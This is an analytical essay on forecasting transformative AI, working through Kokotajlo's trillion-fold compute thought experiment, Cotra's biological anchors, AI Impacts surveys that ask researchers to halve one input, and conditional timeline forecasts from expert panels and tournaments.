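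The sum also assumes that the three trends are independent, so algorithms improve at the same rate whether developers spend 100,000 times more on compute or nothing extra. This is the conversational reading of "all else equal". It is convenient, but it may have contributed to the report's later problems.

### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo tried his own values in Cotra's spreadsheet and found that most of them hardly changed the forecast. Even when he assumed chips would keep getting cheaper at their old pace, her median moved only to about 2045. The training requirement mattered much more, so in 2021 he wrote *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* to get people to argue about that instead.

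In Kokotajlo's scenario, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes computers a trillion times faster. The deep-learning boom still happens, but with far more compute. DeepMind uses 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23 to train AlphaStar, its player of the strategy game StarCraft, and OpenAI does the same with GPT-3. Kokotajlo asks what AI projects could build in this world, and how likely transformative AI is to appear by the end of 2020. He uses that likelihood as a concrete stand-in for the probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough to train a transformative model with 2020's ideas.

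He sketches five projects:

| Project | What developers do | Where the data comes from | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Train a game-playing network the size of a human brain on 30,000 games, then on predicting text and video | Games, the internet, chats with users | About 10^34 FLOP for the games |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a giant language model, then evolve programs that call it many times | The world's text, audio and video | About 10^35 |
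| Crystal Nights | Evolve intelligent creatures in a simulated world | The simulation | 10^41 without shortcuts |
| Skunkworks | Design machines by simulating and improving thousands of variants | Engineering simulations | A million times more per simulation, for a million designs |
| Neuromorph | Simulate a roughly scanned brain, then adjust it over 100,000 generations | A brain scan and a virtual environment | About 10^35 |

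The budget for Amp(GPT-7) can be worked through. Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-7 has 10^17 parameters and learns from 10^17 tokens, so training costs 6 × 10^17 × 10^17 = 6 × 10^34 FLOP, a little over half the budget. Developers then write programs made of many calls to the model, in which one call splits a task into parts and others carry them out. They run 50,000 of these programs for 100 million calls each, keep the best ones, vary them, and repeat the whole thing for 50,000 generations. Kokotajlo's sum for the search is:

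50,000 × 50,000 × 100,000,000 × 6 × 10^17 = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

A reader pointed out that running a finished model takes about two FLOP per parameter, since the figure of six includes the compute used for learning. That cuts the search to 5 × 10^34 FLOP and the two stages together to 1.1 × 10^35, close enough to the budget. The same reader noticed that the sum allows only one token per call, which is a larger problem. At 1,000 tokens per call, the search takes 5 × 10^37 FLOP, or 500 times the budget. The developers could run a smaller search, but nobody knows how small a search would still work.

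Crystal Nights is further from fitting. To fit, it would have to use a million times less compute than Cotra's estimate for evolution. Kokotajlo suggests saving compute by starting with large-brained land animals, making big brains need less food, and breeding directly for intelligence. He estimates only the saving from the choice of starting animals, at perhaps one or two orders of magnitude. The other four or five orders of magnitude depend on breeding being much faster than natural selection, which may well be true but is a guess.

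Kokotajlo's answer was 90 per cent. He would have said 99 based only on his own view of the arguments, but he lowered it to allow for other people's judgement and for possibilities he might have missed. Cotra's median of about 10^35 corresponds to an answer of 50 per cent.

Kokotajlo calculated that someone who answers 80 per cent rather than 50 should have a median about ten years earlier than Cotra's. He moved 30 percentage points of probability from the amounts of compute above 10^35 to the amounts below it, in proportion to the probability already there. This multiplies the probability of each amount below 10^35 by 80/50, or 1.6. Cotra gave about a 30 per cent chance of transformative AI by a little after 2040. Multiplying that by 1.6 gives 48 per cent, so the new median is also a little after 2040.

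Kokotajlo attached "all else equal" to this result, meaning that prices, spending and algorithms stay on Cotra's trends. That assumption is harmless in a spreadsheet, where each trend has its own cell, but in reality a person who thinks 2020's methods are nearly sufficient should also expect investors to notice as the goal gets near. Kokotajlo did expect that, so by his own reasoning ten years is probably too small a shift.

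The alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out in the comments that an answer in orders of magnitude doesn't give a date by itself. If compute grows tenfold every six or seven years, its long-run pace, then 12 orders of magnitude take about 75 years. At the much faster pace at which compute for the largest training runs grew in the 2010s, they take about 12 years. Kokotajlo replied that his scenario was only about how much compute is enough, and that how soon developers get it is a separate question.

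### What the fairy leaves unchanged

In the original scenario of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the fairy only made computers faster. A reader objected that memory and disks would then limit the tasks that processor speed used to limit, and Kokotajlo admitted that he had forgotten about memory. An edit to the scenario now adds 12 orders of magnitude of memory, bandwidth and "all the ingredients of compute".

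Without the edit, the projects would be impossible. At two bytes each, GPT-7's parameters take up 200 million gigabytes, so a developer would need 2.5 million chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to store one copy. Faster arithmetic wouldn't help much with running the model either, because a chip like the one described earlier spends nearly all its time reading the model from memory.

Kokotajlo also asks readers to ignore some side effects. Extra compute might make people take AI safety more seriously, or convince them that they live in a simulation. And with computers this fast, nobody would have reason to develop modern parallel algorithms, which split one job among many chips.

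The point about parallel algorithms is a problem for the phrase "2020's algorithms". After the fairy's visit, a laptop that performs a trillion operations a second would perform 10^24, enough to train GPT-3 in a third of a second. Much of what developers knew in 2020 was how to use thousands of chips in parallel on a single training run, and they would never have had to learn this in the fairy's world. That world would reach 2020 with different algorithms, worse in some ways. Kokotajlo therefore explicitly stipulates that it has the real 2020 algorithms. In Pearl's terms, he sets algorithms as well as compute.

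He is less strict about side effects that help. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger commented that people with this much compute should use it to search for better learning algorithms, not only to train bigger networks, and Kokotajlo invited him to write this up as a sixth project. The scenario therefore excludes ways abundant compute would hold algorithms back but includes a way it would improve them, which pushes the answer up. A forecaster should exclude both kinds of effect to judge whether 2020's algorithms are enough, or include both to predict what would happen after a visit from the fairy.

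"2020's algorithms" makes sense as a set of recipes that people could use on faster machines. A cleaner scenario would have the fairy arrive at the end of 2020, when developers already know the recipes. But they would start learning from new experiments on the first day, and after five years they would be using 2025's algorithms, or something stranger. The scenario therefore needs a short deadline if developers are still to be using 2020's algorithms.

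Kokotajlo's thought experiment adds compute but no training data. GPT-7 needs 10^17 tokens, about 300,000 times as many as GPT-3. If eight billion people each spoke 15,000 words a day, they would take more than two years to say 10^17 words, and almost none of them would be recorded. Kokotajlo relies on the world's video and audio to reach 10^17 tokens, but he doesn't estimate how much of it there is, or how much a model would learn from another billion hours of similar footage.

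Other projects use compute to produce their own data. OmegaStar plays games and the creatures of Crystal Nights live in a simulation, so a trillion times more compute brings them more data, though it is less clear whether it is the right data. A commenter who works in aerospace wrote that engineers often lack good measurements, for instance of how propellant sloshes in zero gravity. More compute can't make up for measurements nobody has taken. Kokotajlo largely accepted this for Skunkworks, but he thought Crystal Nights needed only a complex world, not an accurate one.

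### Reasons to answer lower

Nearly everyone who answered the post's poll agreed with Kokotajlo, who had expected many readers to say 50 per cent, or even 10 or 20. This is weak evidence, since people who answer polls on an AI risk forum tend to expect a lot from AI. Some others he talked to were below 80 per cent, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith at 65.

In an update, he listed ways in which 12 orders of magnitude might not be enough. One is that the scaling laws, the regular curves by which language models had improved with size and compute, break. They had held over about five orders of magnitude, and he gave a 20 per cent chance that they would level off within the next six. In that case, he thought Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar would probably fail.

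The scenario is persuasive largely because it includes five projects, so it matters that two of them would fail for the same reason. If each project had only an even chance of working and the five were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 97 per cent. But if all five would fail because they lacked the same unknown ingredient, having five is hardly better than having one.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a useful objection to Neuromorph by proposing a smaller version that people could actually run. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. At Kokotajlo's figure of 1.2 million FLOP per second per neuron, simulating 100 worms for a day each, over 100 generations, takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which cost around $3 at the time. Shah asked why nobody had used the method to make a convincing worm if it works for people. Kokotajlo answered that worms are harder per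 neuron, because a worm's genes can specify each of its few neurons individually. Shah replied that even if worms were 100 times harder, the search would cost only $300. Kokotajlo asked whether anyone had tried a search that large. Shah thought researchers had tried the approach, though probably with less compute, and Kokotajlo said he hadn't looked into the worm research enough to tell.

Shah's broader reason for a lower answer was close to Cotra's. He argued that engineers don't usually build things much better than evolution does, and that evolution's product took a lot of compute. Kokotajlo was more hopeful because he had been told that neural networks "want to work". He thought the search was more likely to find something about as good as an ordinary network of the same size than to produce only gibberish.

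In a 2023 review, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist praised the idea of starting from an amount of compute and asking what people could do with it. Forecasters usually imagine a technology and ask how much compute it needs, but there may be an easier way to get the same result. The reviewer's objection was that the five sketches describe what goes in and leave the reader to assume that something impressive comes out. Skunkworks, for example, amounts to the claim that engineers would run more simulations. The reviewer added that developers could have tried a small version of Amp with GPT-3, evolving about 1,600 programs over 1,600 generations, and questioned why 50,000 generations would be enough if 1,600 are too few to be useful.

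Kokotajlo conceded that he could have argued more for the results. He had kept the post short, and he was uneasy about publishing designs for AGI that might work. He chose 12 orders of magnitude because of the same unease, though he thought six would have made much the same point.

The choice of 12 extra orders of magnitude is also a problem, because Kokotajlo wanted the answer to shorten people's timelines, and developers were likely to gain the first six long before the twelfth. He argued that someone who answers 80 per cent but gives transformative AI little chance by 2030 must think that needing 11 extra orders of magnitude is far more likely than needing 13, and that nobody knows enough about AI to be so precise. A critic replied that knowing a trillion dollars would buy something is very little evidence about whether a million would, and that if less compute would work, a forecaster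 should describe that scenario instead. Kokotajlo partly meets this objection by suggesting that the number be changed to suit the audience, with 10^29 FLOP for people who all accept 10^35 and 10^41 for people who all doubt it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the starting point of Cotra's method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, from December 2021, he argued that brains and computers use processing so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Such comparisons had produced wrong dates before. The roboticist Hans Moravec used one in 1988 to predict that machines would match people by about 2010. Yudkowsky also thought that whoever built AGI would use methods that nobody had in 2020, in which case Cotra's median is an estimate of the compute needed for a machine that no one will ever build.

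The objection weakens a forecast that uses the median as a best guess more than one that uses the anchors as an upper limit on the compute needed. New methods that developers choose to adopt generally lower the requirement, so if 10^41 FLOP would be enough with 2020's knowledge, it should be enough later too. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the report as a way of bounding timelines more than pinpointing them. But a limit that high is of little use to someone deciding what to do this decade.

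Kokotajlo's scenario is less exposed to Yudkowsky's argument, since a reader can judge what GPT-7 could do from the record of smaller language models, without a theory of how brains compare with chips. One reviewer of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* preferred the scenario to biological anchors for roughly this reason. Both approaches still assume that it is worth knowing how much compute transformative AI would take with 2020's ideas.

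### What went wrong with the 2050s

Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In early 2026, Alexander revisited the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found its premises impressively correct but its forecast about twenty years too late. He attributes the error mainly to its estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold in about seven years, halving every 16 months. In the comments under his essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that this was the only study of its kind when she wrote, that its estimate of the rate of progress was far too low, and that she then rounded the rate down further. He considers the rest of the model more or less right.

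The date in the earlier rough sum depends heavily on the halving time. If algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the total reaches 12 orders of magnitude in about 2049. With the study's own figure of 16 months, it gets there in about 2040, and with a halving every year, in about 2037. The last two dates are a little too early, because they assume that developers have made the whole 100,000-fold increase in spending by then, and Cotra expected that to take decades.

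One commenter argued that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. As evidence, the commenter noted that she later moved in the same direction as general opinion, and by her own account mostly because of thinking and talking rather than events. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose another rate because only one study was available. The commenter then pointed to her 2022 update, which listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. So Cotra had other numbers she could adjust, and a reasonable version of her model could have given an earlier date in 2020. The update doesn't show why she didn't choose such a version, and the commenter admitted that the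 social pressure theory is hard to disprove.

Treating the three trends as independent may also have led Cotra to underestimate algorithmic progress. The AlexNet figure came from years when developers spent relatively little on compute, but she applied a rate based on it to decades in which she expected them to spend up to 100,000 times more. If researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, the rate should have risen with spending, so even a perfect measurement of the 2010s would have been too low for the 2020s.

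The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), in its reading of the same essay, says that current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s and that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. That isn't everyone's view, since the expert panel with a median of 2050 evidently finds the 2050s plausible, although its forecast was for a demanding definition.

Kokotajlo's question is still open. Developers have since built modest versions of parts of Amp(GPT-7), in which language models search the web, write and run programs, and pass subtasks to other copies of themselves. But these developers used both more compute and better algorithms, so nobody knows what 2020's algorithms could have done with more compute alone.

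### If the money stopped

A thought experiment in the other direction appears in the discussion under Alexander's essay. After someone brought up the industry's finances, Alexander considered what would happen if investors lost interest in AI tomorrow. He guessed that Google would hire its rivals' researchers, buy their data centres cheaply and continue after a delay of perhaps a year or two. If every American company gave up, he expected China to reach the same point two or three years late.

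A reader replied on Astral Codex Ten that forecasts like these assume exponential growth in chip manufacturing. After a crash nobody would pay for new chip factories, so the amount of compute added each year would stay about constant. This scenario falls between a freeze and slower growth. If the world's stock of chips has been quadrupling every year, three quarters of today's stock arrived in the past year. Adding that same amount every year would give 4.75 times today's stock after five years if no chips wore out, compared with 1,024 times if the stock kept quadrupling.

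A delay of only a year or two is hard to reconcile with a gap that large, unless AGI is already close or most of the remaining progress will come from algorithms. Another commenter, who believed something like the second explanation, suspected that existing hardware is sufficient because planning programs ran tolerably well on 1970s mainframes. He also suspected that AGI might arrive even if the chip industry more or less collapsed.

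## Surveys that ask researchers to halve one input

Most of the people who guessed about a world with fewer chips were forecasters and their readers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked a milder question of a much larger group, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. It asks them to imagine that the past decade had half as much of some input to AI, such as funding, and to estimate what percentage less progress there would have been.

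In 2023, respondents expected the largest loss of AI progress if the cost of computing had fallen less, and the smallest losses if researcher effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that individual answers varied widely but the expected losses were fairly even across the five inputs. They take this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress. Both the ranking and the evenness are weaker evidence than they look, because the hardware question involves a larger cut than some of the others and some respondents probably misread the scale.

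### The five questions

The survey describes a different change for each input:

| Input | What respondents imagine about the past decade |
|---|---|
| Researcher effort | Half as much effort went into AI research |
| Hardware cost | The cost of computing fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20 |
| Training data | Half as much effort went into making datasets larger and more available |
| Funding | AI research had half as much money |
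| Algorithms | Algorithms made half as much progress |

The hardware question includes a note that a fivefold fall is about half of a twentyfold fall on a log scale, along with sample answers. Someone who thinks progress is proportional to how much computing a dollar buys should write 75, because five is a quarter of 20 and so three quarters of the progress would be lost. Someone who expects a loss of only 20 per cent should write 20.

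Sample answers help people understand the format, but they may also influence the result. If one respondent in ten copied the sample answer of 75 for hardware and would otherwise have said 30, the average for hardware would rise by 4.5 percentage points. That could affect the ranking because the inputs are so close together.

AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes nearly all the questions as identical across the three rounds. The survey gives many of its questions only to random subsets of respondents, so fewer people answered the questions about inputs.

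The rounds aren't fully comparable despite their identical wording, because "the past decade" covers different years in each. For the 2016 round, the decade began in 2006, when few researchers worked on deep learning. For the 2023 round, it began just after AlexNet and ended with ChatGPT and GPT-4. A researcher could therefore give a higher figure for hardware in 2023 than in 2016 without having changed her mind. The 2022 and 2023 rounds are easier to compare, since their decades share nine years.

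### Why hardware may have come first

If costs had fallen as the survey imagines, a dollar at the end of the decade would have bought a quarter as much computing as it actually did, which is a deeper cut than a halving. The reduction over the whole decade is smaller because the two prices start out equal. A laboratory that spent the same amount every year would have bought about 39 per cent as much computing in total. Most AI budgets grew, so more of the spending came near the end of the decade, which moves the figure closer to a quarter.

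Suppose progress depends on an input with constant elasticity *a*, meaning that a 1 per cent change in the input always changes progress by about *a* per cent. If the input falls to a fraction *f* of its actual amount, the fraction of progress lost is 1 − *f*^*a*. The table gives this loss for three elasticities.

| Elasticity | Loss if the input is half as large | Loss if it is a quarter as large |
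|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |

A respondent who thinks compute and researchers both have an elasticity of 0.5 should answer 29 for researchers and as much as 50 for hardware. Hardware would then rank well ahead in the survey, even though she considers the two inputs equally important. Its lead may therefore come entirely from the difference in size between the two cuts.

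The same explanation doesn't work for the algorithms question, because it also changes a rate of growth. At the rate in the AlexNet study, better methods cut the compute needed about 180-fold in a decade. Half as much progress on a log scale would be about 13-fold, so the algorithms question removes a factor of about 13 in effective compute, compared with a factor of 4 for the hardware question. People who thought in terms of effective compute should have expected a bigger loss from algorithms, but respondents overall expected a smaller one.

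The researchers may think that new methods matter less than chips. They may also not think of algorithms in terms of effective compute, and most of them had no reason to know the AlexNet figure. Someone who imagines half as many important ideas, with the best ones still included, would expect a small loss.

Halving the level of an input can be a mild change if the input was growing fast. Suppose funding doubled every two years. Halving it throughout the decade would give each year the budget from two years earlier. Even if progress depended only on money, the field in 2023 would have been about where it actually was in 2021. The right answer is then roughly the share of the decade's progress that came in its last two years. This could be well above the 20 per cent that steady progress would give, since Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the paper, report that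 60 per cent of respondents had seen faster progress in the second half of their time in their area and only 17 per cent in the first.

### What halving the money means

Halving funding should also reduce the inputs it pays for. If respondents understood the question that way, halving funding should cause a bigger loss than halving researcher effort. The losses for funding and data did fall between those for hardware, which were the largest, and those for researcher effort and algorithms, which were the smallest.

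Invented elasticities show how this order could arise. Suppose progress has an elasticity of 0.3 with respect to researchers and 0.4 with respect to compute, and money buys both. Halving researchers then reduces progress by 19 per cent, while halving funding halves both inputs and reduces progress by 38 per cent. The fourfold price difference in the hardware question cuts compute to about a quarter, which reduces progress by 43 per cent. Hardware can therefore rank above funding, even though funding pays for the chips, because the price difference removes more compute than halving the budget does.

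A respondent might instead hold everything except funding fixed, as people usually do when they hear "all else equal". But a field with the same staff, chips and data on half the money has not obviously lost anything, so under this reading zero is the correct answer. The survey doesn't specify which reading applies, and some of its zeros may come from people who read the question this way.

The questions about researchers and algorithms also overlap, because researchers invent the algorithms, so adding the two losses together would count some missing ideas twice. Someone who thinks half the researchers would have found more than half of the improvements should estimate a smaller loss for researchers than for algorithms. A respondent who thinks researchers also contribute in other ways, such as by building datasets and running large training jobs, might estimate a larger one.

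### Why the losses can exceed 100 per cent

The estimated losses from halving each input can add up to more than 100 per cent, even when the inputs don't overlap. Each answer compares the real decade with a different imaginary one, in which only one input is scarcer. If progress needs both chips and researchers, a shortage of either prevents some of the same progress, and that progress is counted in both answers.

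The total depends on how the inputs combine. The table shows three simple possibilities for five equally important inputs.

| How the inputs combine | Loss from halving one | Sum of the five losses | Loss from halving all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| They multiply, and halving any one loses 30% | 30% | 150% | 83% |
| The scarcest one sets the limit | 50% | 250% | 50% |
| Each adds a fifth of the total | 10% | 50% | 50% |

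In the first row, each halving leaves 70 per cent of the progress. All five together leave 0.7^5, or 17 per cent, so the joint loss is 83 per cent. In the second row, the inputs are perfect complements, like the four wheels of a car. In the third row, they are substitutes, so more of one makes up for less of another. The sum of the separate losses matches the joint loss only in the third row.

So an answer of 30 per cent for funding doesn't mean that funding deserves 30 per cent of the credit for AI progress. Credit also depends on the order in which one adds the inputs, as in the earlier example of compute and algorithms. Nor does adding up the survey's answers show what would have happened in a decade when every input was scarce. Such a decade is easier to imagine than one in which only a single input was scarce, because a recession in the AI industry would reduce money, staff, chips and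 data together.

### Zeros and hundreds

For every input, Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0 and 100 than they expected, and they suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. An answer of 100 means that the field would have made no progress with only half of one input, which is very hard to defend. In the hardware question, computing still gets five times cheaper, and in the algorithms question, half of the algorithmic progress still happens. If the elasticity is constant, no finite value of it gives a loss of 100 per cent.

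An answer of zero is less strange. It could come from the odd reading of the funding question, or the respondent may think that researchers duplicate one another's work so much that half of them would have found the same things. That view is still extreme, given that the field kept hiring over the decade.

One likely mistake is to read the scale backwards and write how much progress would remain instead of how much would be lost. On that reading, 100 means that nothing changes and 0 means that progress stops. The mistake also affects answers between these extremes. A respondent who expects a loss of 30 per cent writes 70, and nobody can tell from the data that she meant 30.

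Backward answers would make the inputs look more alike than respondents think they are. Suppose the true average losses are 50 per cent for one input and 30 for another, and a fifth of respondents read the scale backwards. The first average stays at 50, because reversing 50 gives 50. The second becomes 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. No one knows how many respondents made this mistake, but even a modest number could account for some of the evenness that Grace and colleagues found.

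Medians give some protection against misread questions. If 80 people answer 30, ten answer 0 and ten answer 100, the mean is 34 but the median is still 30. On questions about when AI will reach a milestone, the team could exclude people who gave a lower probability for a later year than for an earlier one. But nobody gave an invalid answer to the 2023 questions on the causes of progress, so every misreading that produced a number between 0 and 100 stayed in. A better survey could ask respondents to complete a sentence such as "progress would have been about ___ per cent as fast", and then show them what their answer implies before they submit it.

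### What the evenness says about compute

If there were no misreadings and the answers really are fairly even, they would count against the claim that falling hardware prices caused most AI progress. They would be much weaker evidence about the role of compute, because developers also got more compute by spending more and training for longer.

Consider a decade in which the compute used in the largest training run grew a millionfold, or six orders of magnitude. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 20, and bigger budgets and longer runs account for the remaining factor of 50,000. The survey's hypothetical hardware price would reduce the growth in compute by a factor of 4, or 0.6 of an order of magnitude. Someone who believes that progress depends only on the logarithm of compute should therefore answer 10 per cent, so a low answer to the hardware question is consistent with believing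 that compute explains all progress.

This also limits how useful the survey is for the question about freezing compute. One can try to extend an answer to the case where prices don't fall at all. If a respondent expects a loss of 30 per cent from the imagined price, then assuming a constant elasticity gives a loss of 54 per cent when the price never falls. Assuming instead that the loss is proportional to the missing part of the price fall, measured on a log scale, gives 65 per cent. Both figures describe a world where chips stay expensive but companies can still buy as many as they can afford. A freeze on the number of chips would be far more severe, and none of the five questions covers anything close to that.

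### Who answered

The 2023 respondents had all published recently at one of six leading venues, and 15 per cent of those with working email addresses took part. Grace and colleagues checked whether unusual people had chosen to answer and found no sign of this that would change the results much. But the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years, so for the first half of the decade many had to rely on what they had read or what older colleagues had told them.

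A researcher can also know a lot about AI without having thought about what drives progress across the whole field. Someone who works on medical images knows whether her own project needs more scans or more chips, and may assume that other projects are similar. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive. That figure concerns timing, but I doubt many more had worked out how much progress AI would have made with half the funding.

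The fourth round of the survey probably included too few people from the companies that train the largest models. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the survey's authors warn of this gap in the sample. They think these companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. Researchers at these companies have seen what happens when a training run gets ten times larger, while most academics have only read about it. The company researchers may also overrate compute, because their employers have bet so much money on it.

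### Doubled budgets and unlimited compute

Other surveys have asked about increasing an input. In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers how they would spend the extra money if their own budget doubled. More of them said they would hire people than buy compute. This seems to conflict with the AI Impacts ranking, where hardware came first and researcher effort came near the bottom.

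The two results can both be right, because a budget question is about the gain from an extra dollar and a halving question is about the loss from cutting an input in half. If a laboratory spends $8 million on compute and $2 million on researchers, with elasticities of 0.4 for compute and 0.3 for researchers, halving its compute would hurt it more than halving its staff. But another million dollars would raise its compute spending by an eighth and its staff spending by half, so for small increases, each dollar does about three times as much good when spent on staff.

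A single laboratory can also use methods that others discovered with their own chips, and its director can ignore the compute behind those methods when deciding what to buy. If every laboratory had half as much compute, each would have fewer methods to borrow. Answers about a researcher's own budget are probably more reliable, because researchers regularly make such decisions, but they don't account for this effect across the field.

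In a 2018 survey, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked AI practitioners about unlimited compute. This is like Kokotajlo's Compute Fairy without the upper limit. If a respondent still considers something impossible, she must think it depends on something other than chips, such as a new method or better data. Her answer needn't agree with her answer about halving. She could think that a fourfold difference in hardware prices would hardly have mattered, but that unlimited compute would solve nearly everything, for instance by letting people rerun evolution in a simulation. A survey with only one of these questions can therefore make the same person look like either a sceptic or a believer about compute.

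### From a percentage to a date

To use the halving answers, a forecaster has to convert lost progress into years of delay. In 2023, respondents collectively gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 24 years after the survey. High-level machine intelligence means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Suppose halving some input loses 30 per cent of a decade's progress. If progress remains permanently 30 per cent slower, the 24 years become 24 / 0.7, or about 34, and the date moves to 2057.

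This treats human-level AI as a fixed distance away that researchers cover at a steady speed. The survey allows a rough check because it asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting their answers forward at a constant pace gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 they gave when asked directly. But the same researchers put the automation of all occupations 93 years away, so the agreement between the first two numbers isn't very reassuring.

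The delay could also be much shorter. Losing 30 per cent of ten years' progress means losing about three years' worth at the average pace. If the input keeps growing at its old rate from a level half as high, the field may stay about three years behind, which would move the date to 2050 instead of 2057. This seems the more natural way to extend the answer for funding and researcher effort, because the survey halves the level of those inputs. In the hardware question, prices fall more slowly, so the gap in what a dollar buys would grow from 4-fold after ten years to 16-fold after twenty, and a constant delay of three years would probably be too short.

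## Conditional forecasts from panels, platforms and dialogues

The survey's respondents gave percentages that someone else has to turn into dates. Other forecasters give dates directly but attach a condition, such as AGI arriving this century or nobody slowing AI down. People can easily drop the condition when they quote the date, which changes what the date means.

### What a condition does to a date

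The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey behind the expert panel's median of 2050. AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) took the survey in April and May 2026. They estimated the chance that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80 per cent. Assuming this happens, the median expert's estimate of the year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80 per cent and a median year of 2047.

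Someone who shares the median expert's views gives AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, because 0.8 × 50 = 40. She gives it a 60 per cent chance by 2065, so her unconditional median is about 2057. This conversion is rough for the panel, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. A sceptic who gives AGI a 40 per cent chance this century could also answer 2050 to the question about the year, although she thinks AGI probably won't arrive before 2100.

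Since August 2026, forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government stepping in to slow it. This assumption makes the forecast dates earlier. The group admits it was unclear about this before. Its documentation implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about them and some had assumed the opposite.

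In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. In August he compared real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. Assuming progress does not halt, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60 per cent.

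A forecaster can turn a conditional forecast into an overall one by estimating how likely the condition is to fail and what would happen if it did. Suppose she gives the automated coder a 50 per cent chance by mid-2028 if nobody slows progress and 20 per cent if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a 40 per cent chance. Her overall chance is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 per cent. A student choosing a career needs this overall figure because it accounts for a possible slowdown. An official deciding whether to slow AI down needs the 50 per cent, which is the chance if nobody acts.

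A forecast that assumes progress "as fast as is technically feasible" is also hard to score. If no automated coder exists by 2032, the group could say the condition wasn't met because a data centre was blocked or a company was cautious. The condition needs a written list of what counts as a slowdown.

### Forecasting the inputs one at a time

Forecasters can estimate each input to AI progress rather than the date itself, and a model can then calculate the date. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) made this possible for Cotra's model. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various global risks forecast many quantities, including three that resemble her inputs. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters had answered each question.

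| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 FLOP in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending on that run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

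With Cotra's inputs, the model gives a 46 per cent chance that enough compute for transformative AI is affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' inputs, it gives about 20 per cent, and the median date for transformative AI moves from Cotra's 2050 to about 2090.

Multiplying compute per dollar by the budget gives a largest training run of 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP on Cotra's figures and about 2.5 × 10^25 on the superforecasters', a 150-fold gap before any growth. Part of the gap arises because the tournament asked for the retail price of a chip, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get.

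The gap then widens. If prices kept halving and budgets kept doubling at the same rates for 25 years, compute would grow about a millionfold on Cotra's figures and about 540-fold on the superforecasters'. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress, but this makes up only part of the difference, even if one extends their rate to 2050. They had forecast that rate only to 2030, and only for the narrow task of image classification.

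Spending growth was the largest source of disagreement. Cotra assumed that companies had an incentive to build a transformative model and estimated what they would then pay, while many superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. The superforecasters' spending forecasts therefore include futures where AI disappoints and investors lose interest. Cotra's model requires an estimate of how much companies would spend when transformative AI looks close, but the tournament didn't include that conditional question.

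Forecasting inputs separately also leaves out how they are related. Suppose compute and algorithms each have an even chance of gaining one or three orders of magnitude, and transformative AI requires six in total. The same separate forecasts are then compatible with very different chances of reaching six. If the two inputs are independent, the chance is 25 per cent. If they always rise quickly or slowly together, because investment pays for both, it is 50 per cent. If a shortage of chips always drives researchers to find better algorithms, and plentiful chips always lead them to put less effort into algorithms, it is zero.

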